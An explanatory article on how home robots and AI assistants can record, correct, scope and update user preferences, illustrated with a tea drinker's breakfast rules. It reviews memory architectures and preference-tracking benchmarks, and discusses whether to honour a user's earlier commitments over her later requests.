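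If the robot tests new rules against past breakfasts, as CLIPR would, it can also use the times of those breakfasts to choose which to include. It should include all of them after a correction, but only the most recent ones after a change of mind. The user may not know exactly when she started to like tea, but the robot can place the change between the last tea she refused and the first she asked for.

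People don't always make clear whether they are correcting the robot or telling it about a change. "I like green tea" could be either, and the robot could ask, "Have you always liked it?" One remark can also include both, as in "I've gone off coffee, and I never liked it black." *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. The distinction between correction and change is still useful to a robot deciding what to do with old evidence.

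### Attaching the exception to the rule that failed

Adding an exception to a large set of rules can change answers that were right. The builders of Garvan ES1, a 1980s medical program that added comments to patients' laboratory results, struggled with this problem for years. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) recounts the history of ripple-down rules, the structure Compton and Jansen used to solve it. They had noticed that experts justify a conclusion for the case in front of them rather than explain how they reached it. Similarly, a user who turns down tea and says "I've got a temperature" is giving a reason for today, not a complete account of her tastes.

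For the tea drinker, a small set of ripple-down rules might look like this:

> 0. Always: coffee
>
> — 1. except in the afternoon: tea
>
> — 2. except when she has a cold: tea
>
> — — 3. except when she also has a fever: water

The robot starts at rule 0, takes the first exception that applies, then checks that rule's own exceptions, and so on. The last rule it reaches determines the drink.

The robot added rule 3 on a Saturday when she had a cold and a fever. It followed rule 2 and brought tea, but she asked for water. The robot stores each rule with the occasion that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. For rule 2, that was a Tuesday when she had a cold but no fever. The robot compared the two mornings and asked her which difference mattered. She chose the fever, and the robot placed the new rule directly under rule 2. Rule 3 can therefore affect only occasions that rule 2 would otherwise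 have decided, so it can't change her coffee on healthy mornings. The robot also doesn't need to work out which rule is more specific, because each rule's position determines its priority.

The method depends on her picking the right difference. If she had picked "Saturday", the robot would have accepted it, because the day also separates the two mornings. It would then have brought tea the next time she had a fever on a weekday. Choosing can also be tedious. Richards notes that many systems stopped showing users a list of differences because it was too long to review. A language model could shorten the list to the two or three most likely reasons.

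In the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or changes a rule, so the list only grows. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that PEIRS, which commented on laboratory results at a Sydney hospital, had about 2,000 rules after four years. The largest set in use at a laboratory has about 16,000. Adding rules remained manageable. One set reached 3,000 rules in eight years, and adding them took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. (Compton has a small shareholding in the company that sells this system.) According to Richards, corrections usually go only two or three rules deep.

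In versions that give several conclusions at once, however, two rules can produce the same mistake, and each rule then needs its own patch. Commercial systems can add the repeated patches automatically. A home robot with separate rules for the breakfast tray and for breakfast in bed would need the same feature.

UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules* suggests that the approach suits personal preferences, and describes its aim as making each change without degrading what the system already did well. That aim fits exceptions and mistakes better than changes of mind. When the user comes to like tea, the new morning may look exactly like the old coffee mornings, so there is no difference for her to pick except the date. The robot could use the date:

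> — 4. except since 3 April: tea

This works because the old cornerstone cases happened before 3 April, so they keep their old answers. Rule 4 also comes after rules 1 and 2, so she still gets water when she has a cold and a fever. But each later change of mind adds another dated layer, and after ten of them she would struggle to read her own rules. A home robot should probably archive the layers that no longer affect any decision.

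### What rested on the old rule?

Over the months, the robot may have built a good deal on "no tea in the morning". Suppose it has stored three more things:

- When she has a cold, she wants tea.
- When she has an early train, she wants juice, because coffee takes too long.
- One box of tea a month is enough.

Her preference for tea when she has a cold doesn't depend on the old rule, so it should stay, even if it no longer makes much difference. She chose juice as an exception because coffee was slow to make. If her usual drink is now tea, which takes two minutes, that reason may no longer apply, and the robot should ask her about it. The robot can only notice this if it stored her reason.

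Whether the robot should keep ordering one box depends on where the number came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes this about Smith because he thinks she votes with the party, while Abe believes it independently. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. In the same way, if the user told the robot to order one box, it should do so until she changes the order, but if it worked the number out from her breakfasts, it should work it out again.

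A belief base contains only beliefs that don't depend on others, so anything the robot derived from them disappears automatically once the beliefs supporting it are removed. In practice, the robot has to record which conclusions it derived and from what. A language model loses that information if it writes "one box of tea a month" as just another note in a list.

Suppose the user goes off tea again in the summer. Under AGM's much-disputed Recovery requirement, if you give up a belief and later accept it again, you should get back everything you lost with it. This is reasonable for someone who thinks she has lost a dollar and then finds it in her pocket. It is less reasonable for a reader who learned from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then finds out that the book is a novel. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra had a child, she shouldn't go back to believing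 in both the son and the daughter. The robot shouldn't restore everything either, since the user may have bought a faster coffee machine in the meantime. It would do better to treat the old exceptions as guesses to check, for example by asking, "Do you still want juice on train days?" To do this, it must have marked them as superseded instead of deleting them.

### Keeping what she has withdrawn

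*HabitusMem* applies several of these ideas in a working system for software agents. Each record holds a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status, which is active, superseded or retracted. A record is retracted when the user asks the assistant to stop using a preference, even if it is still true. A small language model, called the writer, reads the user's history and current request and lists the beliefs that matter for that request. A larger model, called the agent, then uses the list to answer or act.

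Whenever the history or the request changes, the writer always makes a new list from the raw log instead of editing its old records, so a mistake in last week's list can't carry over into this week's. But the writer can miss a change of mind if it doesn't see the relevant part of the log. In the tests with questions, it read only the beginning of each history, typically less than a quarter of the whole. In a home, the newest entries are the most likely to contain a change of mind.

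Keeping a record of a preference that the user has withdrawn can help an agent avoid acting on it later. In one test case, a user says, "Please forget that I love modernist architecture more than colonial styles," and later asks for inspiring buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible answers bring up the preference again in different words. The agent rejected all three because a record described the preference and labelled it as retracted. The agent would have had nothing to compare the answers with if the memory had deleted the preference, and it might well have chosen one of the three if the memory had kept the preference without a label.

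A person who says "please forget" may expect the information to be erased. During training, the writer's examples of retracted records named only the topic, such as architecture, and left out the preference itself. In this case, however, the writer added a second record that stated the preference, and the agent relied on that record. A home robot should therefore tell the user whether it has erased something or only stopped using it, and offer both options.

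The researchers tested the system on 5,000 questions about users with long histories, using two agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models. The agents either chose from a list of answers or wrote their own, which another language model scored.

| Score, out of 1 | Qwen, chosen answers | Qwen, written answers | DeepSeek, chosen answers | DeepSeek, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.446 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
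| Full history | 0.569 | 0.227 | 0.522 | 0.302 |
| Plain notes from a similar writer | 0.524 | 0.293 | 0.465 | 0.343 |
| Records with all four fields | 0.537 | 0.326 | 0.484 | 0.382 |

When the agent chose from a list of answers, it scored almost five points higher with the records than with the best of five competing memory systems, but higher still with the full history. When it wrote its own answers, it scored highest with the records, possibly because it no longer had a list to hint at what to look for in a long history and had to find the relevant preference unaided. The records were about one-sixtieth the length of the history.

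The fields for evidence, scope and status raised scores over plain notes by only one to two points for chosen answers and three to four for written ones. Most of the system's advantage came from selecting beliefs to suit the request. Hiding the request from the writer lowered the scores for chosen answers to about 0.40 and 0.34.

In a second benchmark, agents ordered goods and booked services for 56 users. When one user asked for dog food without naming a brand, size or address, the records contained all three, along with beef as the alternative if the usual chicken was out of stock. With Qwen, agents scored slightly lower on average using the records than using the full history (0.329 against 0.338), but with DeepSeek they scored higher (0.357 against 0.312). Agents using the records completed only about 13% of tasks in all four attempts. With plain notes, Qwen completed 17%, so the records'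 extra fields don't always help.

The researchers also wrote short histories to test the fields directly, with ten questions of each kind.

| Correct answers, out of 10 | Qwen with records | DeepSeek with records | Qwen with plain notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference still holds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A newer preference has replaced it | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The user has withdrawn it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| It applies only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |

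The writer labelled the withdrawn preference correctly in all ten cases, but the agents still used it nearly every time. DeepSeek also mostly ignored the condition about the partner, although it was in the records. Ten questions per row is a small sample, but the failures on withdrawn preferences are too consistent to be due to chance.

A home robot shouldn't rely on a language model to follow such labels. An ordinary program could remove withdrawn and superseded rules before the model chooses a drink. The program could then restore the withdrawn rules for a separate check of what the robot is about to say, since they were needed at that point in the architecture example.

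### A robot that edits its rules in English

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that edits its own rules for moving around a building, such as how far to stay from people, as users talk to it. One model describes the scene from the camera image, including the room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is there. A language model then compares the user's remark with the existing rules. It adds a rule if the preference is new, modifies a rule if the user has refined the preference, or replaces a rule that the remark contradicts. These edits cannot change two goals, reaching the destination and avoiding collisions.

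Another language model turns the rules that apply into four numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much weight the robot gives to a short route, its distance from objects, its distance from people, and its speed. A controller trained in advance uses these numbers to steer the robot, so a new rule doesn't require retraining.

If a remark leaves out the context, the language model can fill it in from the scene, which is convenient but can produce the wrong rule. A user who says "keep further away from me" in the kitchen may mean every room, but the robot may store a rule only for kitchens. Deleting old rules is also risky, because a robot that mistakes a one-off request for a contradiction loses the old rule for good.

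In one study, 24 people described how a robot should move through rooms shown in pictures, then rated the rules that two language models wrote from their remarks. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rules averaged 6.35 for Mistral Large 2.1 and 6.08 for GPT-4o, and the accompanying explanations averaged 5.88 and 5.29. A real robot also drove through an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, five times for each instruction. When it was told to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket.

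Not every instruction worked as well. When asked to be efficient in the kitchen, the robot shortened its path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip would take about 33 seconds instead of 14. A user who wanted efficiency would probably be dissatisfied, and couldn't have spotted the problem from the English rule alone.

The evaluation covers new rules much better than changed ones, and it doesn't measure how often the language model picks the right edit when someone contradicts an earlier remark. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting preferences might cause trouble, and suggest that the robot ask the user about a conflict before changing the rules. A change of mind always creates such a conflict, so the robot would normally ask the tea drinker before updating the rules.

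### Letting the user read and change the rules

Because the navigation robot stores its rules in English, each with an explanation of how it follows from the user's remark, people can read them and correct them. Small changes are easy to miss in a long list, though, so after each edit the robot should point out what has changed:

> Old: No tea in the morning.
>
> New: Tea is fine in the morning, since 3 April.
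>
> Unchanged: Water when you have a cold and a fever.
>
> Not sure: Do you still want juice on train days?

The robot could add an example of what it will now do differently, such as "Tomorrow I'll offer you tea or coffee." An example can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the rule, as the slow trip through the kitchen did.

When she edits a rule by hand, the robot should enter the edit in its log, with the date. If a system rewrites its memory from the log, as *HabitusMem* does, a correction made only in the list would be lost at the next rewrite. An undo button would help with slips, and is easy to provide if the robot keeps the rules it replaces. In a shared home, the list may contain things she wouldn't want a guest to read, such as which tablets she takes.

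### The tea rules after three remarks

The table shows what happens to four records over three events. On 10 February she says, "I never minded green tea." On 3 April she says, "I've come to like tea in the morning." On 1 June, after the robot brings up her colds again, she says, "Please forget about me and tea when I'm ill."

| Record | In January | After 10 February | After 3 April | After 1 June |
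|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No tea in the morning" | Active | Narrowed to "no tea except green", with effect from January | Superseded, but kept with its dates | Superseded |
| "Tea when she has a cold" | Active | Active | Active, though it seldom matters now | Withdrawn |
| "One box of tea a month" (derived from her breakfasts) | Active | Recalculated to include green tea | Recalculated from what she drinks now | Unchanged |
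| "Tea is fine in the morning" | – | – | Active | Active |

In July she wakes up with a cold. The rule about colds no longer applies, but withdrawing it didn't ban tea. So the robot offers her tea or coffee, as it would on any other morning, and doesn't mention her throat.

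## How well do today's assistants keep a preference to its context and up to date?

A home robot would probably share its memory design with today's chatbots and software assistants, which researchers have tested much more than robots. In nearly all of these tests, language models simulated the users.

Suppose the robot brings the tea drinker coffee when she wanted tea. Its search of the notes may have found nothing about her and tea, so it guessed. It may have found "no tea in the morning" and wrongly applied it at four in the afternoon. Or it may have been morning, and the robot was still using a note from January although she had started to like morning tea in April. Each mistake counts as one wrong drink in an accuracy figure, but the first calls for better search, the second for clearer conditions and the third for better updating.

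### Notes that never reach the model

After a few months, a user's history is usually too long to give to a model with every request, so many assistants search it for relevant pieces. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether the right preference reaches the model. It covers preferences about how people like to be helped, such as whether an assistant should ask before it sends a message.

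The four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with the names changed so that models couldn't rely on knowing the shows. Each user has 14 preferences, each with one setting for work and one for private life, which sometimes differ. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the assistant does tasks and the user reacts. For each user, five events each change one setting. The assistant then gets new tasks and has to choose a setting without being told which.

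One of the four memory systems keeps a file of notes and shows the model all of it. Another searches old messages. The other two, Mem0 and MemOS, use a language model to extract notes and then search those. The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Memory | Right setting (%) | Right both at work and in private life, where they differ (%) | Right both before and after a change (%) |
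|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search of old messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File of notes | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Model is told the setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random choices would score 45.2% in the first column, so the three searching systems did hardly better than guessing, and they did no better than a system with no memory. In a sample of tests, the searches gave the model an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, while the file of notes did so in 60 of 111.

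In one test, the assistant had to decide how often to contact a user about work without being asked. The user had earlier objected to an unrequested reminder. All four systems had stored the objection, but it reached the model only through the file. The search of old messages returned the reminder without the objection, and with that search the assistant chose to contact the user often.

The searches used the user's latest message as the query, which tends to find earlier conversations on the same subject. A home robot that searched with "What's for breakfast?" would similarly find many earlier conversations about breakfast. It could run a separate search for the user's rules about drinks, but MemPABench didn't test that. The benchmark also covers only four simulated users and two broad contexts.

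A model may select the right preference and still not follow it. For five settings, including keeping replies short and leaving out the reasoning, the model's replies fitted the setting only 60% of the time, even when it had been told the setting and selected it correctly. The figure for the other settings was 95%. One reply that should have left out its reasoning included a section headed "Why that day".

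*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that depend on several related memories, such as an old preference and the update that replaced it. Three existing memory systems missed at least one relevant memory in 58% to 62% of cases. When systems found every relevant memory, average accuracy was still only 50.5%, and telling the model to reconsider the memories before answering lowered it to 48.9%.

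Their own system stores each fact with its validity, its scope and its links to other facts, such as "supersedes". When a search finds one fact, the system also fetches the facts linked to it. If the robot had linked "no tea in the morning" to the note that replaced it, it would always see the two together. A second model then writes advice on which facts apply to the request. Training rewarded this model when its advice improved the answer and penalized it when the advice made the answer worse.

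With GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small model, EvoMemState averaged 61.2 out of 100 over four benchmarks, and the best of nine competing systems averaged 54.2. That is a larger gain than *HabitusMem* got from similar fields, but EvoMemState also changed the search and added the trained adviser, so the fields may not be the only cause.

### The right preference in the wrong context

If the history is short enough for a model to read in full, the model doesn't have to search it, and other mistakes become visible. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 756 cases. In each case, the model was given eight earlier conversations with a user and a new request, and had to state what the user would want this time.

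In one example, a researcher wants help with a paper. The researcher wants to stick to classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, but is happy to use computational methods with Dr. Park, who likes them. The assistant can learn this only from the researcher's complaints about earlier drafts, which hint at the preference without stating it.

Kim and colleagues split each preference into about three parts and compared them with the model's answer. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, captured 65% of what the user wanted, but only 49% of what it listed was correct. The ten models improved by 18 to 30 points on a score that combines the two measures when they were given only the conversations from the right context. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out which conversations mattered.

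The same combined score averaged 42 out of 100 for ordinary histories, 40 when the user had the opposite preference in another context, and 47 when the user had changed their mind. Kim and colleagues had expected changes to be hard, but the models gave the most weight to recent conversations, where the new preference tends to be. A robot that copies yesterday's drink does well after a lasting change for the same reason. CUPID has no cases like the tea drinker's cold, after which the user goes back to the old preference. Focusing on recent conversations would lower a model's score in such cases.

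The researchers also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 used a preference from the wrong context in 86% of them. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%, and in another 50% it ignored the history and relied on the request or on common sense. A stronger reasoner may therefore rely more on the history but still use the wrong part of it.

A language model generated the users and conversations. Human annotators checked that the preferences could be inferred, and the researchers corrected about 9% of the cases. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. The test is easier than working in a kitchen in one respect, because every request names the thing that matters, such as Dr. Chen, while a robot would have to notice for itself that the user has a cold.

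MemPABench, which used much newer models, shows how a preference can lose its context when the assistant writes it down. In a private conversation, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The notes file listed this as a general rule. When the user later wanted several work topics organised together, the file recorded that only as a narrow exception. Three of the four models then handled work topics one at a time in every repeat of the test.

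With the notes file, the assistant carried a setting over to the wrong context in 26.9% of the cases where work and private life differed. These errors made up less than a third of its failures in those cases. Many of the other failures matched the model's default behavior without memory.

### When people would rather the assistant forgot

Users are ultimately the judges of whether a remembered preference is welcome. In a study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied facts about themselves and questions they had recently put to ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine memories about the person and once without them. That person then chose between the two answers.

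| Instruction about memories | Preferred the answer with memories (%) | Preferred the answer without (%) | About the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly help | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Memories helped about as often as they hurt, and pushing the model to use them made the answers less popular. The study used questions chosen because memory made a large difference to the answer, so these rates don't describe everyday use. People also preferred longer answers and ones with more headings, so their choices didn't depend on memory alone.

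Automatic judges favored answers with memories more than people did. Among the pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while a language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time. A developer who tuned a robot to score well with such a judge could end up with one that mentions memories too often, for example by bringing up the user's sore throat every time she asks for a drink.

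The researchers then trained a simple statistical model on people's choices. It scores the two answers on features such as their length, the relevance of the memories and whether the answer assumes too much about the person. It predicted the choices of people whose choices it had not been trained on 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the language model judge. There may be little room for improvement. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they kept to their clear preferences only 73.9% of the time.

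### Preferences that the user has outgrown

A user's preferences may change without the user telling the assistant. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the changes. The model must later pick which of five replies best suits the user, and one of the five fits the old preference.

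One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she likes replies that tell a gentle story. She then goes through a restaurant fire and wins a heritage award, and by late November she is supposed to prefer step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate in December, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while the reply that follows her old preference tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall.

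The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average.

When a model was wrong about a changed preference in HorizonBench, it chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Almost all of this small excess came from the questions by o3, one of three language models that generated the questions. The figure was 38.2% for o3's questions, but 25.7% and 24.6% for those by the other two. HorizonBench therefore gives clear evidence that models have difficulty working out new preferences, but weaker evidence that they tend to keep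 using old ones.

A further experiment used two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 200 of the questions.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Gemini 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

The models had trouble inferring what the event had changed, and finding the right conversations didn't help. They did even worse when they had to rely on their own notes.

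Some of the questions may not have a fair answer, since it isn't obvious that a fire and an award would change someone's preference from stories to plans. When Li, Paranjape and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, at least two chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. On the 42 questions where all three agreed with the intended answer, Gemini 4 scored 76% and GPT-6 Astra 33% when given the full history. Some newer models evidently do much better than the original 25, but not all do.

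The researchers based the frequency of changes on data from 160 real people, who rated their preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six preferences the participant had linked to the event had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be ordinary wavering, which the estimate doesn't subtract. Most of the participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people's preferences may change more or less often.

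A new job or a baby is therefore a good reason for the tea drinker's robot to ask whether her breakfast has changed before it rewrites her rules. HorizonBench doesn't let models ask the user such questions.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark suite that includes PersonaMem-Evo, which follows preferences through several changes. One simulated user likes strenuous hikes, avoids hiking after an injury and then takes up light trail walks. The break from hiking looks like a lasting change until it ends, as does a pregnant woman's switch from coffee to tea.

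The test has 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated people. It scores each question separately and also scores chains of questions about the same preference, which a model fails if it gets any question wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass a chain of three about 51% of the time. Agents averaged 39.6% on single tasks across the whole suite, which also covers changing software and computer commands. Keeping a log of what each memory update replaced, and why, raised this average by 1.5 percentage points. On *PersonaMem-Evo*, the log helped most with questions about how a preference had developed and questions that combined several preferences.

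### Keeping what is still true

A memory that adapts quickly may also discard things it should keep. In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether five memory systems missed changes or lost information that still applied. They generated 15 months of activity for ten simulated users in 16 apps, including email, shopping and fitness apps. At the end of each quarter, GPT-5-mini answered questions about the user using each memory system.

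Some questions are about the details of a known habit, such as the days, times and place of a weekend walk. Others describe a moment, and the assistant must work out what would be useful. For "Sunday 9:15, coffee just poured", the right response is a reminder about the budget review at 9:30.

All the systems did well at the second checkpoint, scoring between 70% and 89% on preferences that had just changed. By the fifth, A-Mem had fallen from 89% to 39% and SimpleMem from 89% to 47%. Both merge new information into existing notes, which seems to mix the old preference with the new one. HippoRAG2 and a plain search of the logs keep each statement separate, and they fell only to 63% and 59%.

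But A-Mem was the best of the five at remembering habits that had stayed the same, because each repetition added another note confirming the habit. No system was best at both. SimpleMem also lost preferences that a user stated only once. For example, one user wrote in an email that they liked to learn from technical white papers and webinars. SimpleMem recalled this for the first three quarters, but then the growing number of records about workshops and cooking crowded it out, and the system inferred that the user preferred hands-on learning. A single remark such as "I don't like tea in the morning" would likewise have to compete with hundreds of records of breakfasts.

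To find out why the systems failed, Xie and colleagues sampled 300 wrong or incomplete answers for each system and type of task. A language model judged whether the evidence cited for each answer was complete and unambiguous. The evidence met that standard in only 2% to 7% of cases, and the researchers attribute those failures to the model that wrote the answer. They attribute the rest, over 93%, to the memory.

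That split probably attributes too many failures to memory. The systems scored 52% to 57% when a question named the habit, but only 5% to 10% with the same memories when it just described the situation, as with the coffee on Sunday. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of working out which habit applies, not to a memory failure, yet the 93% includes failures of this kind. A robot that has stored detailed information about the user's colds has the same difficulty if nothing prompts it to look them up when she coughs.

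### Which failure is commonest?

Assistants that search a long history most often fail because they don't find the preference. In MemPABench, the searches missed it in 98% of the sampled cases. In DynamicMem's questions about the user's profile, the evidence was off topic or lacked the main fact or a detail in at least 86% of the sampled failures. Some of these failures may actually be cases of outdated preferences, because evidence that shows only the old preference also lacks the new one.

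When a model can read the whole history, using a preference from the wrong context becomes a more serious problem, as DeepSeek-R1's errors in CUPID show. This isn't always the most common error, since Llama more often ignored the history altogether.

Outdated preferences accounted for a minority of the errors in HorizonBench, even though every question about a changed preference offered the old one as an option. Outdated preferences can matter more when an assistant has detailed notes but gets no corrections, as was the case in the household tasks for the version of PAHF that only asked questions.

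A home robot can avoid much of the searching because one person's rules about drinks would fit on a page. The robot could give the model all the active rules every time it makes a drink. The notes file in MemPABench works roughly like this, and it was the only type of memory that clearly helped. It was also the one that led the assistant to apply private preferences to work, so a robot built this way would need to record the conditions on its rules especially carefully.

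### From the right rule to the right movement

A robot also has to act on the preference, which *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested with a simulated arm that handles household objects. Some instructions state a preference, such as picking up a mug by its handle, and others only imply it. For instance, the user may say that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, or that guests are waiting for the food, which means the arm should hurry.

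Without special training, the best of six robot models completed nearly every task that came with a preference about movement or grip, but it scored only about 25% for satisfying those preferences. A model scores 100% for completing a task exactly as the user wanted and 0% for failing it. After training on examples with stated preferences, the model scored 82% on similar tasks, but 43% on instructions reworded so that the preference was part of the context. Some of the reworded instructions still contained the key words, so the score for purely implied preferences could be lower.

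Adding ordinary tasks without preferences to the training raised the score on the reworded instructions to 70%. The arm almost always respected the preference when it completed a task, so nearly all the remaining loss came from tasks it failed to complete. But the extra training lowered the completion rate for tasks with a preference about movement from 90% to 67%.

Rearranging the scene caused more trouble than rewording the instruction. The model trained only on stated preferences saw its score fall from 82% to 28% when the layout changed but the tasks and preferences stayed the same. This suggests that a robot could correctly identify which tea a user wants and still fail to serve it after someone has moved the kettle. The benchmark includes no earlier conversations, changes of mind or real robot, so it can't show whether a robot arm would remember next week that a user likes her mug handed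 to her by the handle.

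## Should the robot always follow the latest preference?

On Sunday the user says, "No coffee after six, even if I ask." On Tuesday at eight in the evening, she asks for coffee. She expected on Sunday that she would ask, so her request is weak evidence that she has dropped the rule. Telling the robot at ten in the morning to cancel the rule would be much stronger evidence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. A user called Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

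The argument for following Tuesday's request is that the user has authority over her own life, and a robot that overrules her is treating her like a child. She may also have learned something since Sunday. For example, she may have to drive to the airport at midnight, or her doctor may have found that something other than coffee was keeping her awake.

The argument for following Sunday's rule is that she made it for exactly this moment. If the robot obeys every new request, the words "even if I ask" have no effect. In Homer's story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the story to argue that a system open to revision needn't honour every later request to revise. If something in the situation will predictably capture the person's judgment, refusing protects her agency. The case for refusing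 coffee is weaker, because someone who wants a cup at eight may be thinking clearly.

Philosophers have studied the same conflict in larger decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew considers someone deciding whether to become a parent. Their current values favour staying child-free, but the values they would have as a parent favour having the child. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of what those selves value. The table applies this to the coffee, using invented numbers and counting "no coffee" as 0.

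| Self | Value of coffee at eight | Weights, version A | Weights, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tuesday evening | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wednesday morning | −6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | −1.1 | 0.5 |

The robot should refuse to make the coffee under version A and make it under version B, so the right choice depends on the weights. The method also assumes that a 3 on Tuesday and a −6 on Wednesday are on the same scale. But it does take into account how the user feels on Wednesday morning, which the robot can learn by asking her at breakfast whether she was glad she had the coffee.

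### Comply, remind, delay or refuse

Designers of software that limits screen time face a similar choice. *SwitchTube* (2026) calls such tools commitment interfaces, because the user commits to a goal and the tool holds her to it. The paper describes finding the right level of strictness as a universal challenge, since a commitment may not work if the user can override it too easily.

The robot could simply make the coffee. It could first remind her of what she said on Sunday and make the coffee if she still wants it. It could offer to make it in ten minutes, or it could refuse.

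To compare these policies, suppose that each evening request comes either from a craving she will regret or a good reason she didn't foresee. The penalty is 4 for serving a coffee she regrets and 6 for refusing one she had good reason to want. A reminder stops half the cravings and adds a penalty of 0.1 for the bother. A ten-minute wait stops three-quarters of them but adds a penalty of 1 when her reason is good. The table gives the average penalty per request.

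| Policy | Good reason 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Remind, then comply | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Delay | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refuse | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

With these numbers, refusing is best only if she has a good reason less than about 17% of the time. Delaying is best between about 17% and 55%, and reminding is best between 55% and 95%. Higher stakes favour refusing. If the drink were whisky and she were recovering from alcoholism, the penalty for a drink she regrets might be 40, and refusing would be best up to about 67%.

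The effect of a refusal also depends on the user. If she can walk to the kettle, the refusal only makes coffee less convenient. For someone who can't, such as some of the adults with paralysis who described their preferences to Shankar and colleagues, it may mean having no coffee at all.

The robot can avoid much of this difficulty by asking on Sunday, "What should I do if you ask anyway?" She can then choose the policy herself and name exceptions, such as a late drive. She can also decide how the rule should end. For instance, she might be able to cancel it at any hour, with the change taking effect the next day. She could then still end the rule after thinking it over, but not because of a craving on Tuesday evening.

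### Would a robot's model keep to the rule?

To refuse her coffee, the robot has to act against its usual readiness to help. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested a related ability with 8,707 computer-generated scenes from homes. In one, a woman is crouching against a hallway wall, crying, and there is water on the floor. The robot could put safety first and mop up the water, or it could comfort her first.

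When ten models used in robotics chose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value was the one behind their usual choice, but 13% to 25% of the time when it was a different one. Random choices would have scored about 20%. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated its usual choice would have scored close to zero in the second case, so the models did sometimes respond to the instruction.

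Misunderstanding explains only part of the models' failure. Even when a model could correctly identify the value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. Training raised one small model's score on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%.

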